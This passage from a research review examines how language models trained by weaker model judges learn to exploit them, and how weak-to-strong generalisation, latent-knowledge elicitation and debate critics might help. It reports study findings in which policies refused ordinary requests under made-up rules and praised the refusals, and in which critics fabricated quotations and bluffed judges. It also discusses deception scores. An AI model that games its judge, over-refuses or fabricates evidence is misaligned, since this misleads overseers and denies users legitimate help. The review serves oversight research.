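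They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce these scores. Some judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately, while others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. They then used each small judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the gold judge score the policies on 1,000 new requests.

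The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies trained with those judges.

| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Fell after an early peak |
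| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell after an early peak |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training was a poor predictor of how well its policies would turn out. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that exploited it, while a 4B judge with lower agreement produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones led to a higher peak in the gold judge's scores and a later decline, but never prevented the decline. Even when the 1.7B judge was trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, its policies still got worse late in training, though less severely.

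Reading the answers undermines the apparent success of the 4B and 8B reasoning judges. The researchers inspected over 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 policy trained with the 4B judge. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up for the occasion, and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against them.

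GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, made the same mistake on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where it compares pairs of responses. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, had also learned to manipulate the comparison. It scored 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's much more capable o3.

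The small judges may have acquired the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. If so, a policy that learned to fool a small judge would fool the gold judge too. Policies trained with judges that hadn't imitated this reasoning never earned high scores from the gold judge, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Liu and colleagues treat the imitation as essential to the reasoning judges' effectiveness, but they measure effectiveness by the gold judge's scores, so their results can't show that reasoning judges produce better answers.

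The gold judge's scores also rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. A developer who sees a sudden jump like this should read the responses before accepting it as progress.

### Pairing policies with judges

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues report in *RLLM* that model judges produced lasting gains in mathematics, in contrast to the poor results described so far. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with different judges, none of which saw reference answers, and tested it on five mathematics competitions.

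| Judge | Judge's parameters | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 35.7% |
| Qwen3, the policy's own starting model | 1.7B | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss | 120B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, trained to judge this policy's answers | 32B | 43.4% |

The extra training raised the 32B judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%, but improved the policy by only 1.5 points. The same training did not improve a 1.7B judge, which stayed at about 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. Training the 32B judge on answers from other models didn't help either. Policies trained with those judges scored 40.4% and 41.1%, slightly below the result with the untrained 32B judge. This fits the finding by Singh and colleagues that judges do worse on answers from models they weren't trained on.

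Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the policy. If they are right, their method is of little use to a developer whose policy is the strongest model available. Their closest example of a small judge training a large policy used a 1.7B Qwen3 judge to train an 8B model called OctoThinker, whose average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.3% to 15.1%. The judge was smaller than OctoThinker but better at mathematics, so it was not weaker in the sense that matters here. On one of those benchmarks, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, OctoThinker scored 2.5% before training and the judge model scored 45.2%.

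The study mostly reports final scores, so it gives little information about whether a policy had begun to exploit its judge. A capable judge probably delays exploitation, but its size alone doesn't prevent it. In Wang's experiment, the policy learned to exploit a judge six times its size.

### Checks during training

The most direct check is to test each checkpoint on problems with known answers that the developer keeps out of training, and to stop or return to an earlier checkpoint when accuracy falls. Detecting a fall from 73% to 70% at two standard errors requires about 1,800 problems per checkpoint, or fewer if the developer uses the same problems each time.

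If the real task has no ground truth, the developer has to test the policy on a task that does, such as mathematics in place of business advice. The policy may stay accurate in mathematics while it learns to mislead the judge about business. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no clear answer. Comparison with held-out answers also measures only correctness, so it can miss a policy that states things it doesn't believe but that happen to be true.

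A stronger judge can grade a sample of answers even on tasks without an answer key. In Liu and colleagues' study, this check would have exposed every policy whose gold score fell, but missed those that fooled both judges. A judge from another developer may share fewer of the first judge's weaknesses. The Arena-Hard results don't show how much this would help, because GPT-4.1, which also approved the manipulative answers, comes from the same developer as the gold judge. People should also read some of the highest-scoring answers. Reading exposed refusals of harmless requests, but it may not expose an error in a proof that the reader can't follow.

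The developer can also measure the judge's error rates at each checkpoint, using new answers that experts have labelled. Wrongful approvals can give an earlier warning than accuracy because they can rise while accuracy is still improving, as they did in the invented table. Without ground truth, the developer can't calculate these rates for the policy's real answers, but can insert known errors into good answers and count how many the judge catches. This test will probably overestimate the judge, because the inserted errors lack the persuasive text that the policy has learned to write around its own errors.

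The length of the judge's reasoning is the easiest thing to monitor, and it needs no ground truth. A fall as large as the one from 3,000 words to 500 is a good reason to pause a run and read some verdicts. But a judge may also write less because the policy's answers have become clearer. With the weakened judge, responses got shorter even in the runs where a critic helped the judge stay more reliable. A judge can also write a long evaluation that repeats the policy's mistake, so stable length doesn't prove that a run is safe. This check can't be used when the judge returns only a score.

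## Relying on the stronger model to generalise past its judge's errors

Testing a judge and monitoring the training run can limit the damage from the judge's mistakes, but they don't improve the judge. Some researchers hope that the stronger model can make up for those mistakes. It has already learned a lot about what is true, and it may also represent what it believes. If so, a weak judge only has to give enough examples for the model to learn what the developer is asking for, and the model can then apply this to claims that the judge can't check.

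In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) argued that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so its supervisor only needs to draw out that knowledge. They coined the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where this works and the model outperforms its supervisor.

### The first experiments

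Burns and colleagues used small models to stand in for people and large models to stand in for the superhuman systems that people may one day have to supervise. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on these labels. To see the best the large model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct answers.

This supervisor labels all the examples before the student's training starts and, unlike a judge in reinforcement learning, never grades anything the student writes.

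To measure success, the researchers defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with open models. On a set of science questions, their supervisor was right 83.8% of the time, the student 88.1% and the ceiling model 93.4%, which gives

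(88.1 − 83.8) / (93.4 − 83.8) = 4.3 / 9.6 = 45%

With a much weaker supervisor, which was right only 64.7% of the time, the student reached 77.9% accuracy and the PGR was 46%. The two students did equally well by PGR, but the second gave almost twice as many wrong answers. A developer therefore needs to know the student's accuracy as well as its PGR.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task, and the results varied widely.

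| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses |

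The last task matters most for RLHF because it produces the reward model, and it had the poorest results.

The confidence loss made the largest difference. It replaces each weak label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own prediction, which is first rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. With equal weights, the training target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training on the weak label alone would push the student towards classifying the statement as false, but with this target the student can still classify it as true. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

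The confidence loss doesn't always help. In one of Lang, Huang and Li's tests, on reading questions with the weaker supervisor, it lowered the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 4% to −11%, so the student ended up worse than its supervisor. The method reinforces the answers the student already favours, which helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

### Signs of imitation

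The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

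Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. One possible reason is that a small model's errors don't follow a pattern that a large model learns easily. In experiments with artificial supervisors that made different kinds of error, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

This is a problem for honesty training if the judge's errors are easy to learn. The judge that rejected nearly every correct answer about the capitals of former states made an error simple enough to state as a short rule, and a strong model can learn that rule from a few examples.

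Another experiment suggests that a student may hold more accurate information than its answers reveal. On some of the language tasks, a probe fitted with correct answers read the right label from the untrained student's activations 72% of the time. After the student had trained on weak labels, a new probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the student's own answers. Training on correct labels gave 82%. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar gap in their collapsed policies. In both cases, fitting the probe required correct answers.

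Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. The large models had probably seen many of the tasks in their training text, along with correct answers written by people, which made the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. They also had no particular practice at imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say.

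### A model that reports what the judge would believe

The second reason goes back to Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show and chooses actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The system's predictions depend on knowing about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to tell people what it knows.

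The obvious approach is to ask it questions, have people label the answers and train it on the labels. But a model can fit the labels in two ways. It can report what it knows, or it can work out what the person would believe and report that. Burns and colleagues call the second outcome the human simulator. This simplified example compares the two:

| Situation | Person's label | Report of what the model knows | Report of what the person would believe |
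|---|---|---|---|
| The room is safe and looks safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The room is on fire and looks it | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The room is on fire but the camera shows an old picture | Safe | Unsafe (marked wrong) | Safe (marked right) |

In the first two situations, the honest report and the simulator's report both match the label, so training can't separate them. In the third, only the simulator's report matches, so training rewards it and penalises the honest one. Collecting more labels of this kind makes things worse. If people are wrong about 2% of the cases, an honest model matches 98% of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all of them.

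Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if a developer removes every case in which people might be mistaken, the remaining training data will reward telling the truth and telling people what they believe equally. Which one the model learns will then depend on something other than the labels, such as which is easier to learn.

Honest reporting may be easier to learn than simulating the judge, because a simulator needs a model of the person as well as knowledge of the world, while an honest model can use the knowledge it already has. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a way to use this difference to detect simulators. A simulator has to do much of the same computation as any other model that predicts human behaviour, so a developer could look for signs of that computation inside it. The finding that larger students copied fewer errors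 also gives some support to the hope that honesty is easier to learn.

However, a language model has already had a lot of practice predicting what people write, so simulating a person may add little difficulty. The same probably applies when the judge is a model from the previous generation, because that model learned from much of the same text as the policy. A developer can't find out whether the policy is simulating the judge by checking its answers against the judge's labels, because a policy that simulates the judge will match those labels better than one that answers honestly.

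### Why fixed labels are safer than a judge's rewards

Even if weak-to-strong generalisation works well with fixed labels, it may fail in reinforcement learning. The supervisor in Burns and colleagues' experiments makes a fixed set of mistakes, and the student can't add to them. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers, so it can produce more of whatever the judge wrongly approves.

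Suppose, hypothetically, that a model makes up answers to questions it can't answer. In 98% of cases it states the made-up answer plainly, and the judge recognises it as dishonest. In the other 2% it adds a fake citation, and the judge passes the answer. If a student learns to classify such answers from 1,000 of the judge's labels, 980 of those labels are right. A student that learns the general rule that made-up answers are dishonest fits almost all the data, and may apply the rule to the answers with fake citations too.

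Now suppose that the developer uses the same judge as the source of reward, with 1 point for an answer that passes and nothing for one that fails. To keep the policy close to its starting point, the developer adds a KL penalty of strength β. A standard result gives the best policy under this reward:

new odds = old odds × e<sup>(difference in reward) / β</sup>

Among invented answers, fake citations start at 2%. They rise to about 13% with β = 0.5 and to 99.8% with β = 0.1. The judge is the same in both cases, and its mistake affected only one label in 50 at the start.

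Cundy and Gleave's work with lie detectors comes closest to an experimental comparison. Training on a fixed set of answer pairs led to much less deception than training with GRPO did. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed labels.

Burns and colleagues hoped that developers could use weak labels to train a strong reward model and then use that model to train others, but they didn't study the reinforcement learning step. This approach would give the policy a judge of about its own strength, but the reward model would still have errors that the policy could learn to exploit. The paper lists as an open problem whether such a reward model would remain reliable when used to train a policy. Gao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, because true quality eventually fell in their experiments even with their larger reward models.

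A developer can keep some of the protection by having the judge answer questions with short answers before training, then rewarding the policy for matching those answers. The policy may still learn the judge's mistakes, but it can't persuade the judge to make new ones. This doesn't work for open-ended requests, where someone has to read the policy's response to grade it.

### Keeping only the labels the supervisor gets right

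If the supervisor's mistakes limit what the student can learn, removing them should help. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to use a weak model's internal activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. They trained it on questions with known answers, then used it to pick the weak model's most trustworthy labels on a new set of questions.

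The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the model pairs, with model sizes in billions of parameters. Every method used the same number of training examples.

| Task and models | Weak model | Student before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
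| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtered labels did about as well as correct ones in many cases, though the last row is a clear exception. In the third row they did better, mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. A student trained on the same puzzles with the answer key's moves scored almost as well (43.6%). The filter favoured easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain this student's result, since weak labels for randomly chosen puzzles of similar difficulty led to a score of only 35.9%. Some of the moves the filter kept were good ones that the answer key counts as wrong, which seems to have helped slightly.

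The researchers describe the results as near-lossless, using a measure they call recovery. Recovery is the share of the improvement from correct labels that a method achieves, measured from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR is measured from the supervisor's. In the first row, the untrained student was already far more accurate than the weak model, so it would have a recovery of zero but a PGR of 78%. Random weak labels also produced most of the improvement in the first three rows, so the filter accounts for only part of it.

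The students in the mathematics test trained with GRPO, so this is one of the few weak-to-strong results that involve reinforcement learning. But the weak model had produced its solutions before training, so the students had no judge to persuade.

To use this method for honesty, a developer would need examples reliably labelled honest or dishonest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack these. The filter also worked much less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A filter fitted on factual questions might therefore be unreliable on an agent's claims about its own work.

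Filtering also can't solve the problem that Christiano and colleagues raised. It removes the cases where the supervisor is wrong, which reward a model for simulating the supervisor, but an honest model and one that simulates the supervisor would fit the remaining cases equally well.

### Letting the strong model supply some of the labels

Lang, Huang and Li used the strong model's knowledge to replace doubtful labels from the weak supervisor. They trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With the stronger of the two supervisors, this method raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on reading questions and from 21% to 45%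 on common-sense questions.

The method depends on how well the model can tell what it knows. The researchers trained a classifier for this on science questions with correct answers, then tested it on other questions using AUROC, a score for which guessing gives 50%. It reached 89% on a different set of science questions but only 48%, no better than guessing, on school mathematics. The researchers nevertheless call the classifier's ability to generalise promising.

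If a model being trained for honesty labels its own statements, and it has learned to state falsehoods confidently, its labels will reinforce the habit. Lang, Huang and Li acknowledge that a strong model's deception could make the classifier less reliable.

Another method, label refinement, shows the strong model some of the weak labels as examples and asks it to write better ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, this method is statistically inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right answer even with unlimited data.

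Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, and alignment as a change in how often it uses each one. During refinement, the strong model has to infer from the weak examples which way of answering the developer wants. Suppose it can either report what is true or say what the supervisor would say, and it correctly infers that the developer wants the truth 90% of the time. Then the other 10% of the refined labels say what the supervisor would say, and refining more questions doesn't reduce that share.

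Training directly on weak labels is inconsistent in this theory too, because it combines two biased sources whose errors generally don't cancel. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that would reach the right answer but may not be practical for real tasks. Training on weak labels can succeed in other theories with different assumptions, so these methods may still work on a real model. But the proof does show that collecting more weak labels won't necessarily fix a systematic error.

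### Choosing a supervisor by what the student learns from it

A developer with several possible judges would naturally pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can be the wrong choice. They study students that learn by linear regression, where it is possible to calculate exactly which errors a student picks up. Part of a supervisor's error has a form that the student can represent, so the student inherits it. The rest has a form that the student can't represent, and training filters it out. For the simplest kind of student,

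supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + *A*

where *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. An inherited part of 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, with *A* equal to 2, would give these figures.

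Without correct labels, a developer can't always tell which supervisor is better for the student. Li and Cai construct two situations where all the unlabelled data are identical but the better supervisor in one is the worse in the other. A fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors, because the developer only needs them to compare the resulting students.

All their experiments use artificial data, and they leave open whether the effect is common in practice. Some evidence from language models points the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, because the two have different knowledge and the trained student can combine it. The paper examines this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Li and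 Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

A developer can apply this by training a small policy with each candidate judge and comparing the policies on questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues' results support doing the same for reinforcement learning, since a judge's agreement with their gold judge poorly predicted how well the policies trained with that judge performed.

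### Tests of deception and honesty

Almost all of these experiments measure whether the student gives correct answers. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model behaves well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where it isn't. They call this behaviour weak-to-strong deception.

Their students learned from a weak model's labels which of two responses was less harmful. The researchers gave some students a conflicting goal, either by rewarding them for favouring harmful responses or by also training them on examples of helpful responses. The researchers then identified the test cases that a student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these new errors that occur on cases where the strong model knows the answer and the weak model doesn't. If the conflicting goal causes 100 new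 errors and 35 are on such cases, the score is 0.35.

In the first experiments, with models from GPT-2 up to 6.7 billion parameters, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5. The scores rose as the gap between the two models grew. The pattern was the same when the students were trained only on which response the weak model preferred, without its level of confidence.

A positive score isn't strong evidence of deception, because errors scattered at random would also produce one. If 30% of test cases fall in the area that only the strong model knows, random errors would give a score of 0.3. Yang and colleagues considered this and found that, in the example they examined, the score grew faster than the area as the strong model improved. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

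A simpler explanation is that the weak model's labels are uncertain or wrong where it lacks knowledge, so they train the student less strongly toward the first goal. Any competing goal will then change the student's answers there first, whether or not the student represents what its supervisor knows. The researchers also judged what the strong model knows from a separate copy trained on correct labels, so the score doesn't show that the student knew the right answer.

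Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Training only on weak labels that were correct and confident did not lower the deception scores, so filtering may not be enough. The scores fell somewhat when the weak model trained an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one.

This study concerns harmlessness, so an error means preferring a harmful response, not making a false statement. It trained only on fixed data and left reinforcement learning for later work. One follow-up, *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), applies the idea to negotiations between models of unequal ability. It monitors the models' written reasoning for deception but doesn't train them.

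None of these studies used a weaker judge to train a strong model for honesty and then measured whether the model reported its beliefs on claims the judge couldn't check. The hope that a weak judge can train a strong model to be honest is therefore based mostly on tests of correctness, and a rise in correctness can't show whether the model has learned to report its beliefs or to follow some other rule.

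A direct test would need questions on which the truth, the policy's belief and the judge's belief all differ. Suppose the policy believes the capital of West Germany was Berlin, while the judge believes it was Frankfurt. The experimenter can establish both beliefs with neutral questions before training, as the MASK benchmark does for a single model. The policy then trains on other subjects, where the judge can recognise dishonesty. If it later answers "Berlin", it is reporting its own belief, and if it answers "Frankfurt", it is probably reporting the judge's. The true answer, "Bonn", would score as correct in every experiment described here, but it would mean the policy had either changed its belief during training or said something it didn't believe.

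## Adding a critic to help the weaker judge

A developer can also keep the weak judge and have a model as capable as the policy help it. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed as a training method in 2018. One model answers a question, a second model, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. A judge that can't find a mistake may still recognise it when the critic points to it.

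### How the critic changes the reward

Besides their runs with only a policy and a judge, Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy with a critic. Each round works like this:

1. The policy reasons privately about a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
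4. If a share *r* of the verdicts favours the solution, the policy earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*.

The same model acts as both policy and critic under different prompts, so the two are equally strong, and training updates both. The judge never changes. After training, the developer uses only the model's first answer and runs no debate.

In the problem about the secretary's letters, the policy's solution assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch, and the judge checked only the arithmetic that followed. A critic could have written that letter 9 might arrive later, or that the secretary might have typed it already. The judge can check this just by rereading the problem, without counting the possible orders.

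The critic lowers the policy's reward, but this has no effect by itself, because algorithms such as GRPO compare answers with one another. What matters is how much more approval right answers get than wrong ones. This difference is the same quantity as *q* − *f*, the judge's coverage minus its false alarms. Some invented figures show what a critic can do to it:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference |
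|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| With a critic that finds real flaws | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| With a critic that gets nearly everything rejected | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

The critic in the second row helps even though it somewhat reduces the approval the policy gets for right answers. The critic in the third row gets the most reward but helps the least.

### Criticism that the judge can't assess

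A critic is most useful when it can point to something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail or a sentence in a contract that contradicts the model's claim.

Suppose instead that the policy has made up the year of an obscure treaty. The critic can write that the year is invented, but a judge that doesn't know the year can't tell whether the critic is right. The critic earns reward for every rejection, so it may learn to write the same thing about a correct year. The judge then has two unsupported claims to assess instead of one. The same problem arises when the policy lies about its own beliefs and the critic sees only the final answer.

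Even when the critic finds a real flaw, the judge may not know whether the answer is wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge rules on the final answer, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number. A judge that accepts the criticism may therefore still have to solve the problem itself, which the critic was meant to make unnecessary.

A policy can also write an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that nobody can say where it fails. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical design called prover-estimator debate lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. However, the proof depends on assumptions about the stability of the arguments.

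### Earlier work on debate

Most experiments before 2026 used debate to help a judge answer questions, without training the debaters. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion. That same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. The gains there were smaller, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

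*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters and reported that judge accuracy improved, whereas earlier attempts had found no significant improvement. Its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the study measured the judge's accuracy, not the quality of answers the policy chose itself.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues worked on a related idea called the prover-verifier game, which trains a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this makes the model's reasoning easier to follow, which is a different aim from making its conclusions true.

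### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues compared the best accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems held out for validation.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The critic therefore closed this share of the gap between the judge and the reference answers:

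(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The lower end of this scale is the performance of the policy trained with the judge alone, whereas Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's own accuracy. At the lower bound of the 95% interval for the runs with a critic, 73.69%, the share would be 23%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

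The researchers consider the later part of training more important than the two extra points, and they are right for a developer who has no reference answers and so can't see when accuracy peaks. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak, but with the critic it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so training past the peak does little harm. The judge's agreement with the truth (its MCC) also remained stable for much longer. Training is slower with the critic, because only half of each batch trains the solutions and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

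The policy also stopped adding comments that imitated a reviewer, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Kenton and colleagues also tried this with the judge they had weakened by limiting its reasoning. A critique helped, and adding a round in which the policy answered the critique helped more. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the extra round didn't help with the normal judge, probably because the critique had already kept that judge reliable.

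### How the critic exploits the judge

A critic rewarded for rejections can exploit the judge just as the policy does. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favours long texts. Kenton and colleagues say in their post about the study that accuracy then collapsed.

They fixed this by deducting reward from critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The policy's accuracy developed similarly under all three limits. But a limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly, and even short critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. The researchers think a critic will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it.

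Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It either pointed to steps the policy had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the verdicts.

With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the policy had misread the problem. The policy replied by writing in capital letters and making accusations of its own.

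The same weights write the solutions and the critiques, so a training run meant to discourage dishonesty also rewards the model for fabricating quotations whenever it plays the critic. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt, and they care only about the policy's first answer. They measured whether that answer was correct, but not whether the habit of fabricating evidence spread to it. Using separate weights for the critic would make that spread less likely, but would take twice the memory.

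They expect debate to help by making the rewards on ordinary tasks more accurate, so that a model doesn't learn to cheat on those tasks and then cheat elsewhere. They don't propose it mainly for training on tasks designed to teach honesty.

### Teaching the critic to argue for the truth

A critic rewarded for the truth instead of for rejections would have no reason to bluff. Kenton and colleagues tried this with fixed solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the reference answers to reward only the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict.

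A model that can learn to recognise a wrong solution may therefore still fail to convince a weaker judge that the solution is wrong. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may vary too much to learn from, or that the judge rarely changes its first impression, but they haven't tested which explanation is right. In either case, a more knowledgeable critic might not help much.

All of these results come from competition mathematics, and the experiments score only final answers, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound proof. The judge and the policy are both Gemini models with similar training. A person judging a far more capable system, or a model judging one from another developer, may make different mistakes.

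### A critic that had little to find

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe, Wells's team also trained a policy and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The policy's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism. It used strong, emotive language to call correct answers inadequate, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the final turn, when the policy could no longer reply.

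The policy could still improve because right answers presumably kept some advantage over wrong ones, as in the last row of the invented table. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both the policy and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, but the policy's solutions reached about the same peak accuracy as without those instructions.

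The policies' initial accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues limited their policy's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement, because it could already solve most of its problems. When most answers are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find and earns most of its reward by criticizing correct answers. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and kept their critic's texts short. Without that limit, their critic also exploited the judge.

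A critic can reduce wrongful approvals by making the judge reject more answers, including correct ones, so a low rate of wrongful approvals doesn't show that the critic is helping.

### When the judge can use the critic

Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's verdicts without training on them. Their critic could agree or disagree with an answer. They compared debate with having the strong model argue for its own answer unopposed. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself.

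| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the answer, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
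| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the critic's help, the judge did almost exactly as well as the critic, and wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 points without a matching rise in false alarms. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The small changes in those two rows could be due to chance.

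So a critic can fail to help the judge even when checking is easier than solving. All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of them gave the judge nothing it didn't already have.

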